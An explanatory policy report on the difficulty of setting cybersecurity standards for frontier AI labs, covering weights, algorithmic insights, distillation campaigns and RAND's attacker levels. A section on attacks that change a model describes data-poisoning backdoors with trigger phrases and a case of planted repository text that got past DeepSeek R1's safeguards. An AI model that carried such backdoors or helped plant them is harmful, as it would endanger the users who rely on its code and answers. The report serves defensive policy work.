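# Why cybersecurity standards for frontier AI labs are hard to agree on

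## Frontier AI labs and what a security standard is

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A cybersecurity standard for these companies sets out which protections a lab must have, or what its protections must achieve, in terms exact enough for an outsider to check. The leading labs do not share a standard. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, point to the security policies published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Together, these policies draw on six outside sources, including a US government catalogue of security measures, an audit scheme from the accounting profession and an earlier RAND report.

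### What a lab consists of

A frontier lab has no single physical perimeter, because its staff work in offices while its models run in separate data centers, most of which other companies own.

Anthropic is the easiest lab to describe, because it published a long prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its offices are ordinary city offices, where people with passwords use laptops and have conversations. *Anthropic signs another San Francisco office lease* (Malone Méndez, 2026) lists leases at four addresses on one San Francisco street, totaling about 820,000 square feet. One of the four covers only three floors of its building. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, more than 50 employees worked from a WeWork shared office before the company took its own space there, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Anthropic Inks 24K SF Kendall Square Lease*.

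The heavy computing happens in data centres, warehouse-like buildings full of accelerators (chips specialised for training and running AI models). The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the computers they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes one site, now under construction, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Google DeepMind differs because its parent company runs its own data centres.

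A lab that rents from a cloud company is also renting from a competitor. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists three main cloud suppliers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), further capacity from SpaceX, and chips of four makes. The three cloud companies sell rival AI products, but they have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might learn things about its business that would help them compete. SpaceX is a similar case because it bought the frontier lab xAI and now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

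Labs have begun to move into dedicated data centres. In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced custom-built sites in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, and the first of the dedicated sites opened this year. Under the plan in Anthropic's IPO prospectus, partners find the land and power and continue to manage the sites, while Anthropic leases what is inside. The newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports from the same prospectus that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Because partners manage the dedicated sites, many of the people with access to the buildings work for other companies.

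A lab also has cloud accounts, contractors and customers. Cloud accounts are the logins that a lab's engineers use to control rented machines, and anyone who obtains a powerful enough login can remotely read what those machines store. Contractors do construction, cleaning and repairs, label data, and test models. Customers connect constantly from outside, and Anthropic counted more than 300,000 businesses among its customers in late 2025.

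### How a lab trains, saves, tests and serves a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed scheme, called the architecture, for combining them with an input to produce an output. At the start of training, the weights are random. A program feeds the model some text, and the model predicts the next fragment of a word. The program then measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Many specialized chips, called accelerators, repeat this step over an enormous body of text. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights, cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have taken thousands of years on a single chip. OpenAI shortened the time by using many chips at once.

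Machines break down during runs of that length, so the training program writes a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, to storage at intervals. If a machine fails, the lab then loses hours of work instead of months. Checkpoints start out as weak models and improve as training continues, and a late one may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

A second round of training then teaches the model to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. This round produces more checkpoints. Employees and outside evaluators test some of them for skill and for dangerous abilities, which requires access to a running copy.

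Finally, the lab serves the model by loading copies of the weights onto accelerators, often in several data centres. Customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They send text and get text back, while the weights stay on the servers.

Copies of a model's weights end up in training storage, test machines, serving clusters and backups. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way a thief might get at a model. The size of the files helps the defender somewhat, because frontier weights take up terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice than a stolen document. RAND also points out that most work with a model does not require anyone to read the weights freely, so a lab can put them behind an interface that allows use and resists copying.

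### Why a stolen copy matters

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The police may return a stolen car, but recovering stolen weights would not undo the theft, because nobody can establish how many further copies exist. Weights have probably been copied this way already. RAND cites two leaks that nobody could undo, of a Meta language model in March 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, and ranks at least one of them among the best models of its day.

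The thief also escapes the lab's supervision. Some safeguards, such as request filters and bans on abusive accounts, run on the lab's servers, so a stolen copy lacks them. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is trained into the weights, but further training can remove it.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. At the time of RAND's study, the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. Both obstacles are small compared with the cost of building the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Spending has grown since then, and according to Forlini, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing of all kinds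 in the second quarter of 2026.

People in the field disagree about how much the theft of a model would harm the public. If the model could help an amateur build a weapon, its theft would endanger the public; otherwise, the loss would fall mainly on the company. Mitch and colleagues quote Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, who called fears of large-scale harm from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Anyone who holds that view will see strict security rules as an expensive way to protect a private firm's investment. The case for letting outsiders set a lab's security depends on the belief that theft would harm people outside the lab.

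### The vocabulary of security

Security specialists group their aims under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see or copy a system or its data. A thief who copies a model's weights violates it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system or its data. An attacker violates it by slipping doctored text into the training data so that the finished model writes unsafe code whenever a certain phrase appears. Availability means that the system works when people need it, so an attack that knocks the API offline violates it.

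These aims can conflict. Cutting every network connection to the machines that hold a lab's weights would protect confidentiality very well, but it would also end the online service that funds those machines. The choice of aim also determines which threats a document leaves out. RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not tampering with training data, so a drafter who uses its list of threats needs another source for threats to integrity.

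RAND found 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes by which an attacker can reach an asset, and grouped them into nine categories. They range from exploiting outdated software to bribing or blackmailing staff to taking over the building by military force. RAND found real-world precedents for the vast majority. Some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer sells for $180.

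A control is a specific security measure, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of weights. Each control blocks only some attack vectors, so standards contain long lists of controls. Two-person approval stops a lone employee from copying weights through the official procedure, but it doesn't stop a burglar from stealing a storage drive or an intruder from using a software flaw to skip the approval step.

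A baseline is a fixed set of controls that every organisation of a given kind is expected to have. The payment card industry has one, with twelve requirements for businesses that handle card data. An overlay adds to or changes an existing baseline for a special setting. For example, if a baseline requires every company to encrypt stored files, an overlay for frontier labs might keep that rule and add a daily cap on how much data can leave the machines that hold model weights. Writing an overlay is quicker than writing a new standard, and auditors already know the baseline. But the overlay inherits whatever the baseline's writers assumed about a normal company.

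Drafters also have to choose how to arrange the controls. *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes arranging them by the activities a security programme should cover, by the stage of a model's development, or by the techniques attackers use. IAPS recommends starting with activities, mainly because usable guides of that type already exist, and developing the other two for later use.

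### Where the rules come from

Security rules for a lab can come from three sources. One is a consensus standard, a technical document that interested parties have agreed on and a recognised standards body has approved. An example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 on how organisations should manage their AI systems. A consensus standard is not binding until a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator adopts it.

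A law binds those it covers whether or not they agree, and carries penalties. A company policy is a set of promises that a lab writes itself. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both require stricter safeguards for more capable models, but either company can change its own policy.

Voluntary rules can become law, and the American power grid is the clearest case that Mitch and colleagues studied. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the electricity companies set up a body to write voluntary reliability rules. Some companies did not fully follow them. Congress did not make the rules law and give the body power to penalise offenders until 2005, forty years after the first blackout and two years after another great one.

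No source of security standards is clearly best. Government auditors found that the grid industry's cybersecurity rules still left out parts of recognised good practice, which suggests that companies are lenient when they write their own rules. But the same auditors found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade.

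### Two ways to word a requirement

Whoever writes the rules must also decide whether to make each requirement prescriptive or outcome-based. A prescriptive requirement specifies what an organisation must do, such as having two employees approve every copy of the weights. An outcome-based requirement specifies what the organisation must achieve, such as ensuring that no single employee can copy the weights unnoticed, and leaves the method open.

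An auditor can check the first sentence in an afternoon by reading the approval records. But a lab could pass that check while leaving an unguarded checkpoint on a research machine that the procedure does not cover. The second sentence covers that checkpoint and every other route, but somebody has to judge whether the lab has met it, and two competent auditors may disagree.

Mitch and colleagues found both prescriptive and outcome-based standards in use. The payment card rules are largely prescriptive, which works because shops and banks handle the same sort of data in similar ways. The federal programme for chemical plants, whose legal authority lapsed in 2023, set 18 outcomes and let each plant propose its own measures. That flexibility is useful for a laboratory on an open university campus, where a perimeter fence would make little sense but locks and badge readers on one building would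 be enough. Small organisations often lack the staff to work out their own measures, as some health-care providers told government auditors. This is a weak objection for companies that sign leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because they can afford to hire the staff.

Many schemes mix the two. The card rules let a business substitute another measure if it can prove that the measure achieves the same result. RAND defines each of its five security levels by the attacker it should stop, then suggests a list of controls. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter place both companies at or just below the third level. It is unknown which wording produces better security in practice. Mitch and colleagues looked for an answer across other industries but could not draw a firm conclusion,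 because so little data on the security of the regulated companies is public.

### The decisions a drafter faces

Someone who sits down to write a standard for frontier labs has to settle roughly the following, in this order:

1. What to protect at each stage of a model's life, from training data to the copies that serve customers.
2. Which attackers the protections must stop.
3. How high to set the required level, and for which models, when existing policies and laws already differ.
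4. Which specific controls add up to that level.
5. How much delay to research and service the strictest controls may cause.
6. How far the requirements reach into chip makers, cloud companies and other suppliers.
7. What has to change for other kinds of AI, such as face recognition and robots.
8. Who checks a lab, and what they get to see.
9. How to revise the text as attacks change.
10. How to bring competing labs and governments to accept the same document.

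People can disagree at any of these steps, and an unsettled disagreement at one step tends to return at the next. For example, a lab and a regulator may disagree about the two-person rule at step four because they had different attackers in mind at step two.

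## Listing what has to be protected at each stage of a model's life

Anyone drafting a standard has to list what a lab holds that an attacker might want, and where the lab keeps it. Drafters usually follow a model from data collection to retirement, because the assets and the people near them change along the way. There is no agreed way to divide that life into stages. In 2023, IAPS found several descriptions of AI development but no consensus on one for frontier models. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, has six stages but none for retirement. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from ETSI, has five phases, including the end of a model's life. Neither has a separate stage for a lab's use of its own models. A list for a frontier lab needs at least seven stages: data collection,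 training, post-training, evaluation, internal use, public service and retirement.

### The seven stages

A lab starts by gathering text, code and images, much of it from the public web, and filtering out what it doesn't want. It has to protect both the data and the filters. Data engineers need access to both, and outside data vendors handle some of the material. The main worry is that someone will alter the data, which an attacker can do without breaking into the lab, by publishing text where the lab's collection programs will find it. Theft of the raw data matters less, since much of it is public. The filters have to stay secret because someone who knows how they work can write text that passes them.

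During training, the lab has to protect its checkpoints, its training code, and its knowledge of which settings work. Research engineers need access to all three, and data-centre technicians have physical access to the machines. A thief would target a checkpoint or the code. Someone who only wanted to delay the lab could cut the power or corrupt the storage, and the lab would lose any training done since the last intact checkpoint.

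Post-training is the second round of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. It adds to what has to be protected: example answers, people's ratings of the model's answers, and programs that grade its work. The engineers and contractors who produce this material need access to it, so an insider could alter it to change how the model behaves. The methods are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that many of them are cheap to apply, so a small team could use them to improve a model that anyone can download.

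Evaluation adds test questions, test results and more running copies of the model to what a lab must protect. Employees and outside evaluators need access. If the questions leak into the training data, a model can score well on a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The NSA guidance calls for fresh testing whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model, so a lab returns to this stage repeatedly.

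Staff use the model as a coding assistant before its public release, often giving it access to much of the company's code. This can get around the lab's access rules, because an engineer who has no permission to open a project's files may be able to learn what they contain by asking an assistant that has read them. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security staff at frontier labs see this as a growing concern.

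Once the lab sells access, the weights are stored on many servers, and customers' conversations accumulate alongside them. Customers need only the model's answers, but a competitor can use those as training data. An attacker can also block the service by flooding it with requests. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that the market already handles this threat fairly well, because an outage immediately costs a company revenue.

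When a model is retired, its weights, data and accompanying notes remain. Few people need them, though researchers may want to study the model. ETSI's final principle calls for proper disposal of data and models. But in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, the first model to go through the full process, according to the company's update on that model. A standard that required deletion would conflict with this promise. One that allows archives has to specify how to guard them, since unused copies may go unmonitored.

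### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

A lab can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies anywhere else. RAND's 2024 study includes this rule at its second security level and above. The rule prevents attacks that depend on finding weights on someone's laptop.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper, can't be confined like this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently. The transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, is one example, but it is already public, so only a lab's private improvements on it count as insights to protect. The stakes are high because between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year.

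Stealing a model's weights gives the thief one model that is useful immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole that method before it was published could have made each of their own models more useful.

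Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the central idea of the transformer is short enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A visitor might read an idea off a screen. The same idea may exist in code, in a slide deck and in the memories of thirty people, and securing the code doesn't protect the other copies.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. Those six are former employees, conversations meant to draw out information, reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and training data planted to make a model leak secrets later. The evidence is mostly expert judgment. Twenty specialists at a May 2025 workshop rated how feasible each attack was for different attackers. They worried most about people, including employees who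 let something slip by accident. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These ratings are a reasonable guide to what to check, but they don't measure how often labs lose ideas to each attack.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same attackers as RAND's levels for weights. Each level adds measures to those of the level below and assumes that the lab has also taken the corresponding measures for weights.

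| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds for insights |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Test AI tools on private internal copies; run software that looks for intruders on important computers |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypt devices that hold insights; share sensitive research only with teams that need it; control the use of insights as training data; follow a set procedure when staff leave |
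| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Label documents by sensitivity; ban personal devices and removable drives from AI research; restrict copying and screenshots; screen new hires; block the view through windows |
| ISL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Use air-gapped networks for insight work; require two people for access to the most sensitive insights; ban coding assistants that run elsewhere; plant false information to trace leaks; restrict foreign travel |
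| ISL5 | The top-priority operations of the strongest states | Ban remote work on insights; require government-style vetting; build isolated, shielded facilities; provide living quarters on site |

Compartments, which connect these measures, are groups of people and files closed off from the rest of the company so that one spy or careless engineer can expose only some of its secrets. At ISL2, staff informally share information only with those who need it. ISL3 adds written access lists, code names and separate secrecy agreements. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. This last rule hinders AI research, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

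The specialists largely agreed on the first two levels. At higher levels, some people with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. They also disagreed about measures that slow research. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security was expensive, but they differed over whether a particular lab's ideas were worth the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't settle that dispute, or whether society gains more when labs share their methods than when they hide them. A drafter who includes insights has to consider whether labs should share them, because a rule that protects an idea also restricts its publication.

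### Attacks that change a model

Some attackers want to change how a model behaves rather than steal it. Banerjee and Aarne call the attack sabotage if it makes the model worse at its work, and subversion if it makes the model serve the attacker. Sabotage is relatively easy to notice because the model does badly on ordinary tests, but a subverted model may do well on all of them.

Banerjee and Aarne expect most such attacks to use data poisoning, which means planting doctored material in the training data. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, such as writing insecure code in the earlier example of an integrity attack. To create that backdoor, an attacker could publish documents in which the trigger phrase comes just before insecure code. A more careful attacker could require two triggers at once, such as an American style of writing code and the name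 of a certain company, which the lab's own tests would be unlikely to combine.

An attacker may need very few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic used 250 documents to plant backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number of documents needed stayed about the same as the models grew, even though the larger models were trained on more data. Even the largest was small by frontier standards, so applying the result to a frontier model is an extrapolation. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards.

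A standard against theft could miss all of this, because most of its controls apply to what leaves the lab. Pliny needed only a place to publish text, so a cap on outgoing data, encrypted weights or two-person approval for copying would not have stopped him. Digital signatures, which the NSA recommends for training data, show whether anyone has altered a dataset since it was signed, but not whether it was clean at the time. The guidance therefore also recommends checking data before taking it in. Poisoning is even harder to detect after training, because the poison has become part of what the model has learned and there may be no suspicious file left to find.

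Some controls, such as strict limits on who can edit training data and logs that nobody can secretly change, protect against both theft and poisoning. But a standard that covers integrity also has to require records of where data came from, filters for poisoned text, tests for hidden triggers, and monitoring of the model in use. Banerjee and Aarne consider all of these methods underdeveloped, and they found no integrity equivalent of RAND's security levels. The NSA guidance doesn't fill the gap, since it is mainly for organisations that use AI. It advises them to ask model makers to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. A frontier lab that trains on billions of web pages could honestly certify only that it doesn't know of any such material, not that there is none.

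### Copying a model by asking it questions

Customers who pay for a model's answers could use them to train their own model, without the original weights ever leaving the lab's servers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities, usually at much lower cost. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, faster ones, so *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes adversarial distillation from authorised distillation, which takes place within one company or under a permissive licence.

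On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of adversarial distillation on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies estimated that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, since at least late 2024, through millions of exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot alone allegedly drew on 18 American models. MiniMax allegedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

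The companies allegedly sent requests through many fraudulent accounts and bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid who was asking and from where. If a lab blocked one route, the traffic moved automatically to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Some requests were meant to extract the reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer, which the labs keep hidden. This reasoning is especially useful for training because it contains a method as well as a result. The companies tried to get it by asking a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

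The agencies' claims are unusually specific, but some are better supported than others. They link DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models, and call the company's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Their list of models that DeepSeek targeted includes GPT-5, which came out months after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they offered no direct evidence that the state had ordered or coordinated the campaigns.

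The agencies advise labs to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, compare behaviour across accounts, and share what they find with other companies. A more controversial suggestion is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that each false alarm would leave an innocent customer with worse answers and no way of knowing it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points to companies that buy other people's recorded conversations with a model, a route that account checks may not catch at all.

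### Breach, broken contract or competition

The agencies treat these campaigns as attacks. They described the methods using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and RAND's list of attack vectors also includes "model extraction". The fake accounts and the tricks for exposing hidden reasoning support that view. Without them, distillation looks much more like a breach of contract, in which a customer pays for answers and then uses them in a way the terms of service forbid. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its use on this scale and against the labs' terms.

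China's government regards distillation as ordinary competition. On 9 September its commerce ministry called the U.S. accusations against Chinese AI firms groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly on computing power. It offered talks and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

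The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the allegation of fraudulent accounts. CyberScoop points out that authors, artists and media companies are suing the American labs for training on copyrighted work without permission, which makes it awkward for the labs to complain when others train on their models' output.

A standard could require a lab to detect fraudulent accounts and limit bulk extraction without settling what a court would call distillation. But labs and governments would still disagree about whether distillation belongs within the standard's scope. A lab that sees it as lost sales may ask why a security auditor should be involved, while a government that fears the spread of dangerous abilities will want the auditor to examine it.

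### Two standards applied to one lab

A lab might invent a better way to filter training data, use it to train one model, and sell access to the model through an API. One possible standard would protect only the model's weights, and another would protect every asset.

| Stage | Main assets | What a "weights only" standard requires | What an "all assets" standard adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data, the filtering method | Nothing | Record the origin of data; check it for poison; limit who knows the method |
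| Training | Checkpoints, training code | Keep checkpoints on approved servers; log every copy | Guard the code; log changes to code and data |
| Post-training | Checkpoints, ratings, grading programs | The same as for training | Have a second person review changes to ratings and grading programs |
| Evaluation | Running copies, test questions | Let evaluators use the model but not copy it | Keep questions out of training data; search for hidden triggers |
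| Internal use | Weights, code that assistants can read | Keep the weights on approved servers | Give each assistant only the access its user has |
| Public service | Weights, answers, customer data | Stop weights from leaving the servers | Detect bulk extraction; protect customer data; keep the service running |
| Retirement | Old weights, data and notes | Guard or delete every copy of the weights | Guard or delete the data and notes as well |

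If a burglar steals a backup drive that holds an unlisted checkpoint, the lab has failed both standards. But the lab could still comply fully with the "weights only" standard even if an engineer joined a rival and explained the filtering method, a stranger poisoned a public code repository, and a competitor distilled the model through a thousand fake accounts.

The narrower standard is easier to audit, because an auditor can count the servers that hold weights but not the people who understand a filtering method. A lab could also implement it sooner. A broader standard could still set a different level for each kind of asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Protecting the insights more than the weights would make less sense, since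 a thief with the weights can work out some of the ideas behind them. Banerjee and Aarne found no existing levels for poisoning and backdoors, so a drafter who wants to cover those threats would first have to define the levels.

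## Deciding which attackers the standard must stop

After listing a lab's assets, the drafter must decide which attackers the lab has to keep away from them. Ordinary good practice will stop an amateur, but stopping a foreign intelligence service may mean rebuilding data centres and limiting who can work on a model. Much of the discussion of this choice uses terms from RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attackers into five categories and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

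### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were government information security specialists. Only two specialised in insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access, either by choice or under coercion.

RAND included an attack vector on its list of 38 if it had a real-world precedent. It also included some that most of the experts thought were likely to appear soon, mainly attacks specific to AI, and a few that several experts said states had used in cases that are not public.

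The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They saw draft scores, argued about them in workshops and proposed changes, though most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND set the final scores by judging where opinion centred rather than averaging. It disregarded anyone who called an attack impossible for a category of attacker that had already carried it out.

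Each of these scores estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack with a low score may still work for someone if a thousand groups try it, and a lab with much better defences may stop an attack with a high score. Drafters can use the scores to decide which vectors to take seriously, but not to calculate how often a lab at SL4 would lose its weights.

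RAND defines each category of attacker by the people, time and money behind one operation. From SL3 upwards, it also asks for several independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces another.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit for one operation | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Not specified |
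| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 8 |

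Resources determine the category, and the names in the second column are only examples. The same intelligence agency can therefore appear in both of the last two rows. SL4 covers operations that a leading agency can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the few that a top state treats as priorities.

RAND's wording is more cautious at higher security levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the relevant operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable without help from national security agencies, though a draft standard for that level has appeared since. RAND also says its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A lab could have every control on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a crime syndicate, or it could keep the syndicate out by other means.

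### One route, five attackers

Software flaws are one route into a lab that becomes easier to use as an attacker gains resources. An amateur can download a toolkit such as Metasploit, which tests computers for flaws that are already publicly known. This works only if the lab has been slow to install updates, but even security companies are sometimes slow. The people who broke into the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

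A professional hacker with a few weeks can search more of the lab's machines for an old flaw, and also try flaws that someone has reported but the software's maker has not fully fixed. Installing updates quickly prevents most of these attacks.

A crime syndicate may have a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know of or hasn't fixed yet, so installing updates won't protect against it. RAND therefore advises a lab at SL3 to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access or ability. The lab should run as little software as possible near the weights, so that there are fewer flaws to exploit.

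A leading state agency may have many zero-days, so it can break through several layers of defense in one operation. RAND gives the example of OpenSSL, which protects much of the world's internet traffic and had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years. Attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so an agency that searches systematically probably has several unreported ones at any time. For a top-priority operation, a state can also assign a team to study one lab's systems and build attacks specifically for them.

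The price of a single attack is a poor guide to whether a state would attack. RAND points out that a state has usually paid for its tools already and can reuse them, so one more target costs it very little. Even if a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000, a lab isn't necessarily safe from a state that wouldn't spend that much to attack it.

RAND placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack vector it counters. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the first three categories of attacker and higher for states. A lab therefore needs a defence against each of those eight to reach SL4, but not to reach SL3.

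### Why the experts disagree about states

The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do and which controls belong at SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about states. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states.

Anyone who believes that SL3 is enough has to assume that states mostly break in by ordinary means, such as stolen passwords, old software and careless staff, and that they would give up if those means failed. The first assumption is plausible because each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and an exposed zero-day soon stops being useful, so an agency will prefer ordinary methods where they work. But SL3 is supposed to block those methods, and it is hard to believe a state that sees frontier AI as a strategic prize would then give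 up rather than use its better tools.

The pessimists can cite RAND's list of severe breaches at several US intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. A lab has to guard against every kind of attack, including bribery, burglary and tampering with equipment before delivery, because an attacker needs only one chain of attacks that works. These cases show that states can beat strong defences, but such defences may still stop some attacks or slow them down. Delay is valuable because a model loses much of its worth when better ones appear, so a theft that takes two years instead of two weeks may yield an obsolete model.

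Nobody doubts that states have the resources. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, and testimony in which the FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The disagreement is about how often states succeed against a very well defended target, and public evidence can't settle that. Sophisticated intruders usually stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they know about never become public. Counting publicly known attacks would therefore understate states' abilities.

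The missing evidence could also support the optimists' view, because the public rarely hears about attacks that good defences stopped. Experts who have seen secret evidence can't share it with the others, so the others have to decide how far to trust them. No lab is known to have reached SL4, so there is no track record of defences at that level.

RAND's analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A lab is much harder to defend if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against domestic companies, because those services can use state powers openly.

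### Insiders

RAND puts insiders in the same category as crime syndicates because it thinks the two take a similar level of investment to stop, though the measures only partly overlap. This grouping is reasonable for a disgruntled engineer who acts alone, but it understates the danger of an engineer who works for a foreign intelligence service, because that person has an employee's access along with the tools and advice of an SL4 or SL5 attacker. A foreign service can also place an agent among a company's job applicants, which RAND lists as another attack vector.

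The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Interfaces that make the weights harder to copy would ease the conflict, since fewer researchers would need full access.

U.S. law limits how private employers can investigate applicants. They can confirm degrees and past jobs and, with the applicant's written permission, order a report from a background-check company. Federal law bars most of them from using lie detectors to screen applicants. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, most employers may ask about criminal convictions only after making a conditional job offer. An employer also generally may not reject an American citizen for having been born in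 China or Russia, even if its security team is worried about those countries.

Government vetting goes much further. Applicants for a security clearance list their foreign contacts, travel, debts and past addresses, and lying on the form is a crime. Investigators interview people who know them and search government records that no company can see. The government keeps checking people after they receive a clearance. A lab can't get clearances for its staff on its own, because a government agency has to sponsor each one and the person has to need access to classified information. Clearances are also normally open only to citizens, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers American labs employ. SL5 is the only level at which RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for top-secret material.

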